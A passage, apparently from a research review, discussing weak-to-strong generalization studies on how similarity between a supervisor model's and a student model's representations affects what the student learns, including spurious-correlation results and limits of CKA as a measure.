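The last two experiments covered 52 language models, counting the two students. In all three experiments, the student's errors rose with the predicted quantity. This was true even when the researchers retrained all of Qwen-7B, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the quantity tracked the student's errors much better than the width of the supervisors' representations did.

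This is stronger evidence for representations than anything available for CKA or neighbor overlap, but Xue and colleagues had to choose b and a cutoff for which directions to keep, and the theory doesn't fix either value for real models. If a developer could find good values only by checking the outcome, the link would look stronger than it is. The supervisor's own accuracy would also be a hard baseline to beat, because a supervisor that represents more of what a task requires will usually be more accurate too.

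Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors that differ from them. Another example by Xue and colleagues shows how this and the previous result can both be true. The student represents the label exactly, while the supervisor represents it mixed with noise of its own and has an average squared error of 0.40. The student learns to reproduce the supervisor's answers almost perfectly on the training data, yet its error on new inputs is only 0.16, because the supervisor's noise corresponds to nothing in the student's main directions and so doesn't carry over. A difference between the models therefore helps when the supervisor's errors depend on something the student doesn't represent, and hurts when the supervisor lacks something the student could have learned, but CKA falls in both cases.

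Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, reach a similar conclusion about misleading clues, such as the pasture behind most photographs of cows. In their mathematical model, supervisor and student share the features that determine the label, an assumption they connect to the Platonic representation hypothesis, but may represent the background differently. The student gains more over its supervisor when their background features differ, provided that unusual backgrounds are equally common in the two models' training data. If they aren't, the student may fail to improve on its supervisor however much data it receives. In this theory, the only similarity that affects the gain is between the background features, so two models could have a high CKA because they share the features that determine the label and still differ completely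 in their background features.

Both theories are about training a student, whereas a supervisor that checks finished answers needs to represent whatever separates true claims from the false ones that the supervised model accepts. A directional measure for that purpose would need examples of the supervised model's actual mistakes, and a developer who had them could measure false agreement directly.
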